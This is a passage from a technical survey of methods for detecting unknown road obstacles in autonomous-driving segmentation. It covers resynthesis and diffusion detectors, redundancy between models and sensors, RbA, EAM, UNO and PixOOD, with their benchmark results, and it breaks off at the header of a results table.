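The erasing detector also depends on an accurate road outline. Its FPR95 on LostAndFound rose from 2.3% with hand-drawn outlines to 68.5% with outlines from a segmentation network, because the detector never examined obstacles that the network had left outside the road. Lis and colleagues argue that missing these obstacles is safe, since the vehicle will drive only on areas that the same network labels as road.

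### Denoising features instead of images

Diffusion models, which underlie many modern image generators, learn to remove noise added to their training data. The obvious way to build a detector from one is to add noise to a photograph, let the model remove it, and look for places where the result differs from the original. Researchers have done this for medical scans and factory inspection, but removing the noise takes many steps in sequence, and street images are large and varied.

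Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, avoid generating an image at all. Their detector, DOoD, works on the feature vectors that a segmentation network computes for each small patch of the photograph. During training, a small network sees features from known classes with random noise ε added, and learns to predict that noise. At run time, DOoD adds noise to each feature vector in the new image and compares the prediction ε̂ with the noise it really added:

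score = −(ε̂ · ε) / (|ε̂| |ε|).

If the noise is (1, 2), a prediction of (2, 4) points the same way and gives −1, the least suspicious score, while (2, −1) is at right angles to the noise and gives 0. The model should predict the direction more accurately on familiar features than on unfamiliar ones. DOoD repeats this at 25 noise levels and averages the result with the energy score from the segmentation model's logits.

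Galesso and colleagues compared this score with the error from a full reconstruction of the features. Reconstruction did worse, even at each method's best noise level. On the 60 RoadAnomaly images that Lis, Nakka and colleagues had collected, it reached 84.6%, compared with 86.7% for the score. On a new benchmark of everyday scenes with 150 known classes, it reached 42.4%, compared with 50.4%. Reconstruction was also far more sensitive to the noise level.

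DOoD must not become too good at denoising, or it will denoise unknown objects as well. An early version used a U-Net, the usual network for diffusion models, which also uses neighbouring patches when it denoises each patch. It could reconstruct the inside of an unknown object from its surroundings, and reached an AUPR of 67.3% on RoadAnomaly, compared with 84.7% for a network that processes one patch at a time. The autoencoders of the previous section had a similar fault, since they reproduced whatever they were given.

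DOoD detects large, odd objects well but does less well on small ones. Galesso and colleagues attribute this to its coarse feature grid, where a distant piece of debris fills only a small part of a patch. Vojíř and Matas give a similar explanation for DaCUP's trouble with distant obstacles.

### Moving the generator into training

A generator can also be used only to produce training data, so that it does not have to run in the vehicle. Hariat, Laurent and colleagues designed a generator called Robusta for this purpose in *Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation*. Ordinary generators produce artefacts when a label map contains something odd, so Robusta first turns the labels into a rough image and then refines it. Hariat and colleagues inserted foreign shapes into label maps, labelled them as cars because the generator has no class for them, and generated street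 scenes from the altered maps. They then trained ObsNet, the error-predicting network described earlier, on these scenes.

Training ObsNet on Robusta's images instead of with adversarial attacks raised its AUPR for unknown objects from 10.9% to 15.6% on the simulated StreetHazards images. On the real photographs of BDD-Anomaly, its AUPR rose from 1.7% to 5.5%, barely above an ensemble's 5.2%. On the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a simpler detector trained on Robusta's images had a lower AUPR than ObsNet with adversarial attacks (70.3% against 75.4%) but a higher component-level F1 (48.2% against 45.1%).

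NFlowJS follows the same principle with a different generator, a normalizing flow. It pastes generated patches into the training images and trains the segmentation model to assign equal probability to all classes on those patches. In the comparison by Vojíř and Matas, NFlowJS reached an AUPR of 85.6% on the obstacle track and 89.3% on LostAndFound, ahead of every detector that rebuilds an image at run time.

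### How the detectors compare

The table combines results from Shoeb and colleagues with SynBoost's LostAndFound scores and the running times from Vojíř and Matas. The last row is RbA, the leading method on the obstacle track, which generates no images. Running times are in seconds per 1280 by 720 pixel image on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

| Detector | Obstacle track AUPR | Obstacle track FPR95 | LostAndFound AUPR | LostAndFound FPR95 | Seconds |
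|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original resynthesis | 37.7 | 4.7 | 57.1 | 8.8 | 0.65 |
| JSRNet | 28.1 | 28.9 | 74.2 | 6.6 | 0.09 |
| DOoD | 64.3 | 2.6 | 79.5 | 3.7 | – |
| SynBoost | 71.3 | 3.2 | 81.7 | 4.6 | 1.62 |
| DaCUP | 81.5 | 1.1 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 0.80 |
| RbA | 95.1 | 0.1 | 79.3 | 22.6 | – |

On LostAndFound, whose streets resemble the training data, DaCUP scores above RbA and close to the top method in the ranking by Shoeb and colleagues, which reaches an AUPR of 85.1%. Later detectors have a clearer lead over DaCUP on the obstacle track, where the roads are unfamiliar. Some of that lead comes from outlier exposure, which means training on stand-in unknown objects, but RbA still reaches an AUPR of 87.9% there without it. The lead is larger when whole objects are counted, with an F1 of 46.0% for DaCUP and 78.4% for the best detector in the survey.

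The erasing detector is missing from the table because its scores differ between papers. Lis and colleagues report an AUPR of 67.5% on the obstacle track, while Vojíř and Matas list 54.1%. Both report about 82% or 83% on LostAndFound.

### Is generation too slow?

Generating an image takes less time than its reputation suggests. In timings by Vojíř and Matas, the maximum softmax probability took 0.47 seconds and the original resynthesis detector took 0.65. These are complete systems with different segmentation networks, so the ratio is only a rough guide. In the same test, two detectors that perturb the input or compare features with stored statistics, instead of generating images, took 3.85 and 15.46 seconds.

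SynBoost looks slow mainly because of the segmentation network it was built around. On an older graphics card, that network took 1.26 of the 1.51 seconds per image, while the generator took only 0.19. A light version with faster networks needed 0.175 seconds per image. It was less accurate than the full version, with an AUPR of 36.0% rather than 55.1% on the Fishyscapes validation images, but still far more accurate than the rebuilt original, which scored 5.7%.

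DaCUP's 0.80 seconds per image is still slow for driving, since a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in that time. The erasing detector took 6.9 seconds on a much faster card, nearly all of it for inpainting, and the same car would travel 96 metres in that time. Lis and colleagues had not optimised the code, and suggest using the slow version to find obstacles in recorded video for use as training data. Speed alone is not hard to achieve. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists a 2015 detector that rebuilt patches of motorway at 10 frames a second, but its average AUPR was 22.5% when Vojir and colleagues tested the method on other roads.

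Full reconstruction with a diffusion model is slow because it needs one pass through the network for every noise step. DOoD can process all its noise levels in parallel. With five levels instead of 25, it runs about as fast as earlier detectors, and its AUPR on RoadAnomaly falls from 89.1% to 86.1%.

Modern image generators produce far more convincing street scenes than those of 2019, but there is little sign that they have revived the resynthesis approach. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses the original resynthesis detector, SynBoost and JSRNet as its examples of reconstruction methods, which it calls effective but computationally demanding and less suitable for real-time use. Its example of a diffusion detector, DOoD, does not generate an image. Di Biase and colleagues had expected their detector to improve as generators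 did. The erasing experiment gives reason to doubt this, because a second copy of the photograph worked almost as well as a plausible empty road, which suggests that a more realistic empty road would add little.

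## What is gained by comparing several models, moments or sensors?

Resynthesis checks the labels against an image generated from those same labels. A second source with its own view of the scene, such as another model, an earlier frame, a laser scanner (lidar) or another part of the driving software, can check them more directly. When two sources disagree about the same place, at least one is wrong. Agreement proves much less, because both can make the same mistake, and measurements suggest that they often do.

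### How often two detectors miss the same obstacle

Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both miss a given obstacle with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. More generally, if both have the miss rate p,

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the detectors miss exactly the same obstacles. With ρ = 0.5, both detectors miss 2.6% of obstacles, ten times as many as under independence. Adding the second detector then roughly halves the number of missed obstacles instead of dividing it by twenty. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause, such as fog or a gap in the training data, defeats both detectors.

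*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured the correlation ρ for pairs of small image classifiers. Two networks trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71 on handwritten letters and about 0.74 on small photographs. Training them on separate images lowered this to about 0.58 and 0.66. Giving them different architectures made almost no difference.

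The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the photographs into eight equal groups by the two networks' combined softmax entropy. For networks trained on separate images, the correlation was about 0.99 in the most confident group and 0.25 in the least confident one. The confident groups presumably contain few errors, which makes their values less certain. Still, the two networks tended to share their confident mistakes, which are the ones a second network is most useful for catching, since softmax already gives some warning of the others.

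Training the networks to make different mistakes helped only a little. With a mild penalty for shared errors, the correlation on letters fell to about 0.5 and the pair's combined accuracy rose from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3 but also cut the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. Giving the networks different inputs worked better. When each of five networks received a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25.

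Showing that the correlation is low also takes many test obstacles. With p = 5%, it takes about 1,500 to show with 95% confidence that ρ is below 0.05, even if its true value is zero. About 1,200 obstacles without a joint miss would show directly that the pair misses fewer than 0.25%. Measuring the correlation therefore saves no testing, and both numbers of obstacles become impractically large at the very low failure rates a car needs.

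### A second model of a different design

*Failing to Learn* (2017) describes early versions of this check, which ran several networks on one image, or one network on an image and its mirror image, and treated inconsistent outputs as signs of an error. Ensembles also rely on disagreement, but their members usually share a design and training data. In the street photograph, the check would flag the fallen box if the main model labelled it "road" and a second model labelled it "car", but would miss it if both chose "road".

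When the models share mistakes, a larger share of the alarms are also false. Suppose the main model mislabels 5% of pixels and the second model 10%, and that they choose the same wrong label wherever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, disagreement catches 90% of the main model's errors, and about a third of the flagged pixels are errors of the main model. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, disagreement catches only 25% of the main model's errors, and these make up about a sixth of the flagged pixels. The other flagged pixels are false alarms, where only the second model is wrong.

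When two models give conflicting labels, the conflict doesn't show which one is wrong, so the system needs a rule for combining their outputs. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three such rules for object detectors: keep an object if any detector reports it, if at least half do, or only if all do. With only two detectors, "at least half" means the same as "any", so a majority vote needs a third. A vehicle that must not hit an obstacle would use "any", but it would then also brake for every detector's false alarms.

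No voting rule can recover an object that every detector misses. Nagao and Machida use this fact to set limits on the reliability of voting. In their example, two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle, and neither finds a dog. At least one detector is right about two of the three objects, and both are right about one, so the reliability of any voting rule lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Engineers can calculate these limits before choosing a rule. If the upper limit is too low, they need a different detector, because changing the voting rule won't raise it.

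### General vision models as a second opinion

A street-scene network should share fewer mistakes with a model trained on very different images. CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text, learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, from July 2026, uses CLIP to check gaps in the predicted road.

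The method starts with Mask2Former, a segmentation network that proposes 100 masks per image and estimates the class of each. One of these masks consistently covers the road. The method fills in the outline of this mask to find gaps, which are areas inside the outline that the mask doesn't cover. It then cuts out each gap and has CLIP compare it with descriptions of the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If CLIP is more than 80% confident in one class, the method treats the gap as a known object. Otherwise, it flags the gap with an anomaly score of 0.99.

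Everywhere else, the method keeps the scores of Maskomaly, an earlier detector that also works without retraining the segmentation network. On the 100 validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the gap check raised Maskomaly's AUPR from 17.2% to 67.4% and lowered its FPR95 from 35.7% to 11.2%. Adding broader descriptions, such as "an unexpected object on the road", raised the AUPR to 75.0%. On the 60 RoadAnomaly images, the AUPR rose only from 73.2% to 75.3%, and the FPR95 stayed at 28.9%. None of these tests separates CLIP's contribution from the gap search's.

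CLIP examines only the gaps in Mask2Former's road mask. If the mask includes the fallen box, there is no gap and CLIP never receives the box. A box at the edge of the road may also go unchecked, because it can appear as a dent in the mask's outline instead of a hole inside it.

Segment Anything is a general model that outlines whatever object a user or program points to. Shoeb and colleagues describe methods that prompt it with the regions a first detector flagged. This removes some false alarms and merges fragments into whole objects. But Segment Anything outlines only what it is prompted with, so it can't recover an obstacle that the first detector missed.

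### The same scene a moment later

A system with only one model can check it by comparing its labels across successive frames. If the label of a place on the road changes from "road" to "car" and back within a second, at least one of those labels is probably wrong. The system first has to correct for the vehicle's own movement, and even then the change may be real, because an object may have moved into or out of that place. If the system can't tell which frame is right, it can wait for more frames, but the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime.

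If a network makes the same mistake in every frame, comparing the frames won't reveal it. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so a network that labels a box as road in one will probably do so in the next. For their estimates of test data, Gottschalk and colleagues roughly assume that frames are strongly correlated when the car has moved less than a metre and only weakly correlated after ten metres. At 50 km/h and 25 frames a second, a car moves 0.56 metres between frames.

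In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) tested how stable obstacle detectors are over time. They adapted three existing datasets and built a fourth, AsRO, from long videos recorded in China. Its obstacles include traffic cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins. Their 11 baselines were nine single-frame methods (including softmax, the maximum logit and RbA) and two video segmentation networks (M2F-Video and DVIS). They also introduced two video methods. The better one, CC-SAM2, adds a decoder for known classes to SAM 2, the video version of Segment Anything, and processes two frames at a time.

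Rai and colleagues measure consistency on the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame of a clip, as the share that the detector flags in every frame. If there are 1,000 such pixels and the detector flags 800 in each frame, but only 500 are flagged in all frames, the consistency is 50%. A detector could score 100% by flagging the whole image, so they calculate the same figure for the background and take the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives this mean in percent.

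| Benchmark | Frames | Location | Best single-frame method | M2F-Video | CC-SAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | 1,004 | Germany | 60.2 | 43.1 | 43.3 |
| LostAndFound | 1,779 | Germany | 52.1 | 35.1 | 54.2 |
| LidarSOD | 2,421 | India | 37.8 | 20.4 | 40.5 |
| AsRO | 12,480 | China | 1.6 | 1.9 | 8.3 |

Methods that use single frames can detect well by AUPR but be inconsistent over time. On SOS, RbA had a higher AUPR than the maximum logit (86.2% against 74.4%) but a lower consistency (44.7% against 60.2%). Some of the differences probably come from the choice of threshold, since measuring consistency requires first deciding which pixels to flag. The energy score had a consistency of exactly zero on all three benchmarks where it was tested, despite an AUPR of 65.9% on SOS.

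The evidence for using video is mixed. CC-SAM2, which uses video, had the lowest FPR95 on all four benchmarks, including 6.2% on LostAndFound, where the best single-frame method had 22.8%. But it was worse at finding whole objects on LostAndFound, with a component-level F1 of 14.7% against 46.7% for the best single-frame method. On AsRO, every method's F1 was below 1%.

It is unclear whether CC-SAM2's advantage comes from the extra frame or from SAM 2's extensive pretraining. M2F-Video also uses several frames, but it was less consistent than the best single-frame method on three benchmarks. Adding more frames to CC-SAM2 lowered its AUPR on SOS from 65.3% with two frames to 42.6% with four and 16.9% with eight. Rai and colleagues suggest this happened because the frames were too far apart, at about three per second. They did not include a one-frame version in this comparison.

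### Camera against lidar or radar

A lidar measures an object's shape without having to identify it. If it records a surface 40 centimetres above the ground where the camera's label map shows flat road, the label is probably wrong. A radar can keep measuring distance when low sun blinds the camera. But neither sensor can check every label. A lidar gives little help in telling an asphalt pavement from a road at the same height, and Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* that real scans are sparse and incomplete, which makes unfamiliar objects harder to identify.

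Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often camera and lidar fail together. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a driving dataset, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The first three columns of figures below follow directly from their results. The last two show how many objects both detectors would have missed if their misses were independent, and the correlation that the real figures imply.

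| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The sensors fail fairly independently near the car but much less independently at long range, where a warning would leave the most time to react. Distance is a common cause of failure because a remote object covers few pixels and returns few laser points. The overall correlation of 0.40 is still lower than the correlation between two classifiers given the same images, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

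These miss rates may include objects that the camera saw but placed at the wrong distance. An object counted as found only if its predicted and true bounding boxes, seen from above, had an IoU above 0.3. For an object 40 centimetres wide, a position error of about 22 centimetres is enough to count as a miss. The objects also all belong to known classes, so the rates don't measure how often both sensors would miss a fallen box.

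Cao and colleagues also looked for rules about which sensor to trust. The camera was the only sensor to find 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, so it adds most to the lidar for small objects. Their rule for a cone or pedestrian with fewer than five laser points is to trust the camera, but the camera was the only sensor to find the object in just 54% to 67% of such cases. Because they counted only real objects, these rules don't show how often a sensor reports something that isn't there, which a vehicle must also consider when only one sensor reports an object.

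Two sensors can also disagree when neither has misread the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a calibration fault shifts one sensor's data relative to another's while each still appears to work normally. If the lidar's assumed direction is off by one degree, a box 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to the side of its true position. Delayed or frozen frames cause similar problems. Such an offset should cause disagreement across much of the image, whereas a mislabelled box causes it only locally, so where the sensors disagree can help to distinguish the two causes.

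### Consistency checks between modules

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) combines many such checks to work out which part of the software has failed. A diagnostic graph links each check to the failures it could reveal. For example, one check compares the obstacles found by camera and lidar, and another compares the camera's obstacles with a list fused from both sensors. Checks can also compare outputs from different moments.

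If only the camera-lidar test fails, either sensor's detector could be wrong, or the alarm could be false. If both tests fail, one of the algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the results, which here is a single camera fault. But a false lidar obstacle that the software has copied into the fused list would produce the same two results. The graph can therefore also include known relations between modules, such as how a sensor's error affects the fused list. Even so, in the localisation example of *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), the tests identify the faulty module for certain only if there is just one fault.

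Antonante and colleagues also allow for unreliable tests. In their probabilistic model, each failure i has a chance d(i) of triggering the test if it is present and a chance a(i) of triggering it falsely if it is absent. The test passes with probability

P(pass) = Π (1 − d(i)) × Π (1 − a(i)),

where the first product covers the failures that are present and the second covers those that are absent. With d = 0.9 and a = 0.05 for both camera and lidar, the camera-lidar test raises an alarm with a probability of 0.905 if one sensor's detector misses an obstacle, and 0.99 if both do.

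The second figure is wrong when both detectors fail from a common cause. If both miss the same box, their outputs agree and the test will probably pass. Antonante and colleagues allow for this in another of their models, which lets a test pass when all the failures it checks are present. They still found the probabilistic model effective in practice. In a driving simulator running Baidu's Apollo software, their monitors detected failures early enough to stop the car before an accident in realistic scenarios, usually with less than five milliseconds of computation. The vehicle's designers decide how it should respond to a detected failure.

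*Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simpler approach used on automated shuttles. An error in any one diagnostic module puts its whole group into an error state, so the system doesn't have to determine which module is right. If the sensor group reports an error, the system ignores the state of the perception group, which depends on the sensor group. This avoids a string of alarms about one broken sensor, but it could hide a separate, simultaneous perception fault.

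## How do current detectors find objects the model was never taught?

Most of the highest-ranked detectors work on a single image, with no second sensor or earlier frame for comparison. Some train on objects that stand in for unknown ones, some look for pixels that fit no known class, and others measure how different an image patch is from anything in the training data. The best of them reach an AUPR above 90% on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Nearly all of those train on stand-in objects, and researchers disagree about how much this shows about detecting objects that are really new.

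### Training on stand-in objects

In outlier exposure, the stand-in objects usually come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. Engineers select photographs whose objects don't belong to the Cityscapes classes, cut out an object such as a suitcase, and paste it onto a Cityscapes street image. They then fine-tune the segmentation network to respond differently to the pasted pixels.

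Maximized Entropy, which uses whole COCO images instead of cut-outs, trains the network to be undecided about outliers. On ordinary pixels, the loss is still −log p(true class). On outlier pixels, a loss that favours high entropy is

−(1/C) Σ log p(c),

where C is the number of classes. In a three-class model, softmax values of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give a loss of 2.03, while three equal values give 1.10, the lowest possible. At run time, the detector uses the ordinary softmax entropy as its score. A filter similar to MetaSeg then removes some of the false alarms.

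Shoeb and colleagues measured the effect of this training on the DINOv2 model described earlier, without the filter. The AUPR of softmax entropy rose from 42.7% to 81.5% on the obstacle track and from 36.9% to 85.4% on LostAndFound. They attribute the improvement to a change in the kind of uncertainty. Without outlier training, the network's uncertainty about an unfamiliar object is epistemic, which a single softmax output does not reveal. Training on outliers turns part of it into aleatoric uncertainty, which softmax entropy measures.

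PEBAL uses the energy score instead. It lets the network decline to classify a pixel, with a penalty that depends on the pixel's energy. PEBAL was still unreliable after training with stand-in objects, with an AUPR of only 5.0% on the obstacle track.

*DenseHybrid* (2022) combines an estimate of how well a pixel fits the known data with one from a classifier trained to separate known pixels from stand-in outliers. It reached 87.1% on the obstacle track. However, Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) point out in *RbA* that DenseHybrid used a different fine-tuned model for each benchmark and drew its outliers from several datasets, so it had more varied examples than most of its rivals.

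### How Mask2Former pairs masks with classes

The networks used by these three methods originally classified each pixel separately. Mask2Former instead classifies each of its masks as a whole. *On Advantages of Mask Level Recognition for Outlier Aware Segmentation* (2023) describes this as separating localisation from recognition.

Mask2Former contains a set of learned vectors called object queries. Each query n produces a mask M(n), which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs to the region. The same query also produces a list of class probabilities P(n), which includes a "void" option for a region that matches no class. The score of class k at a pixel is then

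L(k) = Σ P(n, k) · M(n),

where the sum runs over all queries. A query's class probabilities must sum to one, but the mask values at a pixel don't have to. If every mask leaves out the fallen box, all its class scores are close to zero. An ordinary softmax over the classes at each pixel has no such outcome.

Training matches each true region to one query, so the queries specialise in particular classes. Nayal and colleagues tested this by keeping only the query that specialised in a given class. The IoU of most Cityscapes classes hardly changed, although it fell for rare ones such as train, truck and bus. Each query therefore behaves much like a separate detector for its own class.

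### The "rejected by all" score

RbA, short for "rejected by all", adds up the class scores and reverses the sign:

RbA = −Σ tanh(L(k)).

The tanh function maps each positive score to a value between 0 and 1. A result near 0 means that the pixel does not match any known class, so it may belong to an object the model was never taught.

Suppose a model has one query each for road, pavement and car, and each query gives its own class a probability of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97 respectively. On a pixel of asphalt, the road mask is 0.99, the pavement mask 0.01 and the car mask 0. The road score is 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.970, and the pavement score is about 0.010. Applying tanh to each score and adding the results gives 0.76, so RbA is −0.76. On the fallen box, the masks are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.04. The table also includes a pixel on the kerb, where the road and pavement masks are both 0.5.

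| Pixel | Road score | Pavement score | Car score | Negative maximum score | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.970 | 0.010 | 0 | −0.97 | −0.76 |
| Fallen box | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.039 | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Kerb | 0.490 | 0.475 | 0 | −0.49 | −0.90 |

Both scores rank the box pixel as the most suspicious. The negative maximum score, which is the maximum-logit method applied to Mask2Former, also places the kerb halfway between the asphalt and the box. RbA instead adds the kerb's two half-strength class scores together, so the kerb counts as known.

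This fits what Nayal and colleagues measured when they used both scores on the same network without outlier exposure. RbA's AUPR was only slightly higher, at 78.5% against 77.3% on the 60 RoadAnomaly images and 61.0% against 58.5% on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images. Its main advantage was fewer false alarms, with FPR95 falling from 16.9% to 11.8% on RoadAnomaly and from 22.1% to 10.6% on Fishyscapes. Most of RbA's high AUPR therefore comes from the underlying network. The image encoder also matters a great deal, since replacing the transformer encoder with an older convolutional one, ResNet-101, lowered the AUPR on RoadAnomaly to 38.1%.

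RbA can also use outlier exposure. Nayal and colleagues pasted objects from 300 COCO images into street scenes and added a loss for each pasted pixel,

max(0, 5 + Σ tanh(L(k)))².

The loss is smallest when every class score is zero, so training pushes the known classes' scores on the pasted object toward zero. Training updated only 0.21% of the network's parameters. AUPR rose to 85.4% on RoadAnomaly and 70.8% on Fishyscapes.

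Summing class scores helps at kerbs but can hide an obstacle. If an object looks a little like a car, a wall and a truck, and each of those classes gets a score of 0.3, RbA is −0.87, which rates the object as less suspicious than plain asphalt. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows a related weakness in real images, where RbA marked only parts of damaged tyres. RbA also raised false alarms on roadside vegetation and distant buildings. Zheng, Guo and colleagues combined RbA's score map with features from Segment Anything and an outline of the road, which raised the component-level F1 on the obstacle track from about 60% to 70%.

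If the road mask covers the whole box, RbA gives the box the same score as asphalt, and changing the scoring formula cannot separate them. The model has to produce different masks, and fine-tuning on pasted objects is meant to train it to do so.

### Mask2Anomaly, EAM and UNO

Mask2Anomaly, EAM and UNO also build on Mask2Former, and all three find whole objects better than RbA does. Mask2Anomaly adds a contrastive loss, which trains the network to separate its scores for known regions from those for stand-in objects. It also changes the attention mechanism and refines the resulting masks. On the obstacle track, its component-level F1 is 68.2%, compared with 57.4% for RbA, although its AUPR is slightly lower, at 93.2% compared with 95.1%.

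EAM, the method in *On Advantages of Mask Level Recognition for Outlier Aware Segmentation*, gives each mask a single outlier score and combines these scores with those from the pixel classifier. It also uses the void option. When engineers paste in stand-in objects, they train all the masks of known classes not to cover them. An object's pixels then tend to get similar scores, so the detector is less likely to split the object into fragments. EAM's F1 is 75.6%.

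UNO extends EAM with an extra output trained to recognise the stand-in objects. Its final score combines that output with the model's uncertainty about the known classes. In principle, the two parts complement each other, because an obstacle that looks nothing like the stand-in objects can still match every known class poorly. UNO reaches an F1 of 77.7%.

These detectors depend on Mask2Former's queries, so engineers can't simply attach them to another kind of segmentation network. Shoeb and colleagues consider the benchmark versions of RbA, EAM and UNO impractical for a vehicle because they use an image encoder with about 200 million parameters. The large encoder may explain why RbA scores 95.1% on the benchmark, compared with the 91.8% that Nayal and colleagues reported using a smaller one.

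### PixOOD step by step

*PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2024) models what known classes look like and flags whatever doesn't fit. It doesn't need stand-in objects or Mask2Former.

The detector first divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. DINOv2 turns each patch into a list of 1,024 numbers, its features. DINOv2 learned from a large collection of unlabeled images. Its weights stay frozen, so training on Cityscapes cannot narrow what its features can represent.

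PixOOD then summarises the features of each class with up to 1,000 learned prototypes, which are points in feature space placed so that every training patch has one nearby. A single average doesn't work well because a class contains very different patches. For example, the average of a car's wheel and windscreen may resemble neither. PixOOD uses only patches in which more than 90% of the pixels have the same label.

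The method for placing the prototypes resembles k-means clustering, which moves each prototype to the centre of the patches nearest to it. Ordinary k-means squares the distances, so a few odd patches can pull prototypes away from the rest. PixOOD minimises the average over patches of

Σ w(k) · (d(k)/β(k) + log β(k)),

where the sum runs over the prototypes k of the class and d(k) is the unsquared distance from the patch to prototype k. The scale β(k) adapts to how densely the patches lie around the prototype. The weight w(k) is larger for nearer prototypes. Early in training, several prototypes share a patch, and later the nearest one takes nearly all the weight. The method also moves any prototype with too few patches to a random new position. In a small demonstration with 50 prototypes, k-means ended up with 9 useful ones and the full method with 32.

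For each known class, PixOOD then describes a patch by only two numbers. One is the distance to the nearest prototype of that class. The other is the logit from a small classifier trained on the same features. Vojíř and colleagues fit a two-dimensional bell curve (a normal distribution) to these pairs for known patches, and assume a very broad one for unknown patches. If z is the pair, the likelihood ratio is

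r(z) = p(z | known) / p(z | unknown).

A low ratio is suspicious, but it has no natural scale. PixOOD therefore converts it into

score = 1 − (share of known training patches with a ratio of r(z) or lower).

If 40% of road patches in the training data have a ratio at least as low as that of a new patch, the new patch scores 0.60, which is ordinary for road. If only 1% do, it scores 0.99. A threshold of 0.95 therefore gives false alarms on 5% of ordinary road patches, and an engineer can choose this false alarm rate without any examples of obstacles. The rate holds only on roads like those in the training data.

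Combining the two numbers works much better than using either alone. Averaged over three road datasets, the AUPR was 73.9% for the classifier's maximum softmax probability, 81.1% for the distance to the nearest prototype, and 94.8% for the full method. With one prototype per class, the full method reached 88.1%. Increasing the number of prototypes from 200 to 1,000 added only 0.7 points.

For obstacle detection, PixOOD compares each patch only with road and pavement, and counts anything that fits neither as an obstacle. The journal version of the paper, also titled *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025), reports that this version scores 88.9% on the obstacle track and 85.1% on LostAndFound, while a version that compares patches with all 19 classes scores 82.6% and 64.2%. The higher scores therefore come from finding things on the road that aren't road, which is easier than distinguishing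 unknown objects from known ones. Outside the road, the road-and-pavement version flags almost everything.

PixOOD also flags unfamiliar examples of known classes, such as a convertible with an open roof. By Guérin and colleagues' definition, that would be a false alarm if the segmentation model labels the car correctly. PixOOD can also leave holes in the detected region of a large obstacle because it scores patches separately.

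### Learning what unknown objects look like

PixOOD assumes a broad distribution for unknown patches, whereas UEM learns one from stand-in objects. Its score is also a likelihood ratio, which in logarithmic form is

score = log p(x | outlier) − log p(x | known),

where x is the list of features at a pixel.

The ratio helps with known objects that are rare. Suppose a tram and a fallen box both have a density of 0.001 under the known data, because trams are uncommon in the training images. A detector that uses only this density can't tell them apart. If the tram has a density of 0.0001 under the outlier data and the box has 0.05, the ratios are 0.1 and 50. An early detector that relied on the density of known features alone, called Embedding Density, reached an AUPR of 0.8% on the obstacle track. (It did better on LostAndFound, with 61.7%.)

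*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a network can estimate the likelihood ratio without modelling either density accurately, because it only has to tell the two sets of examples apart. UEM's results support this. The version of UEM that models both densities reached 88.3% on the obstacle track, while a version trained to discriminate between them reached 94.4%. The 2025 method also represents its own uncertainty, because stand-in objects differ from real unknown ones.

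LR applies a similar ratio to features from Segment Anything and scores whole segments instead of single pixels. Its F1 of 78.4% on the obstacle track is the highest in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues. But an obstacle without a prompt gets no segment, which probably explains LR's FPR95 of 100% on LostAndFound. If more than 5% of the obstacle pixels have no segment and share the lowest score with ordinary road, any threshold that catches 95% of the obstacle pixels also flags the entire road.

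### Results on the two road benchmarks

The table combines figures from Shoeb and colleagues with those in the journal version of *PixOOD*. NFlowJS trains on patches it generates itself, and the synthetic version of UNO also uses generated outliers instead of real objects. All figures are percentages. AUPR and FPR95 treat obstacle pixels as positives, while F1 counts whole objects.

| Detector | Stand-in objects | Obstacle track AUPR | Obstacle track FPR95 | Obstacle track F1 | LostAndFound AUPR | LostAndFound FPR95 | LostAndFound F1 |
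|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
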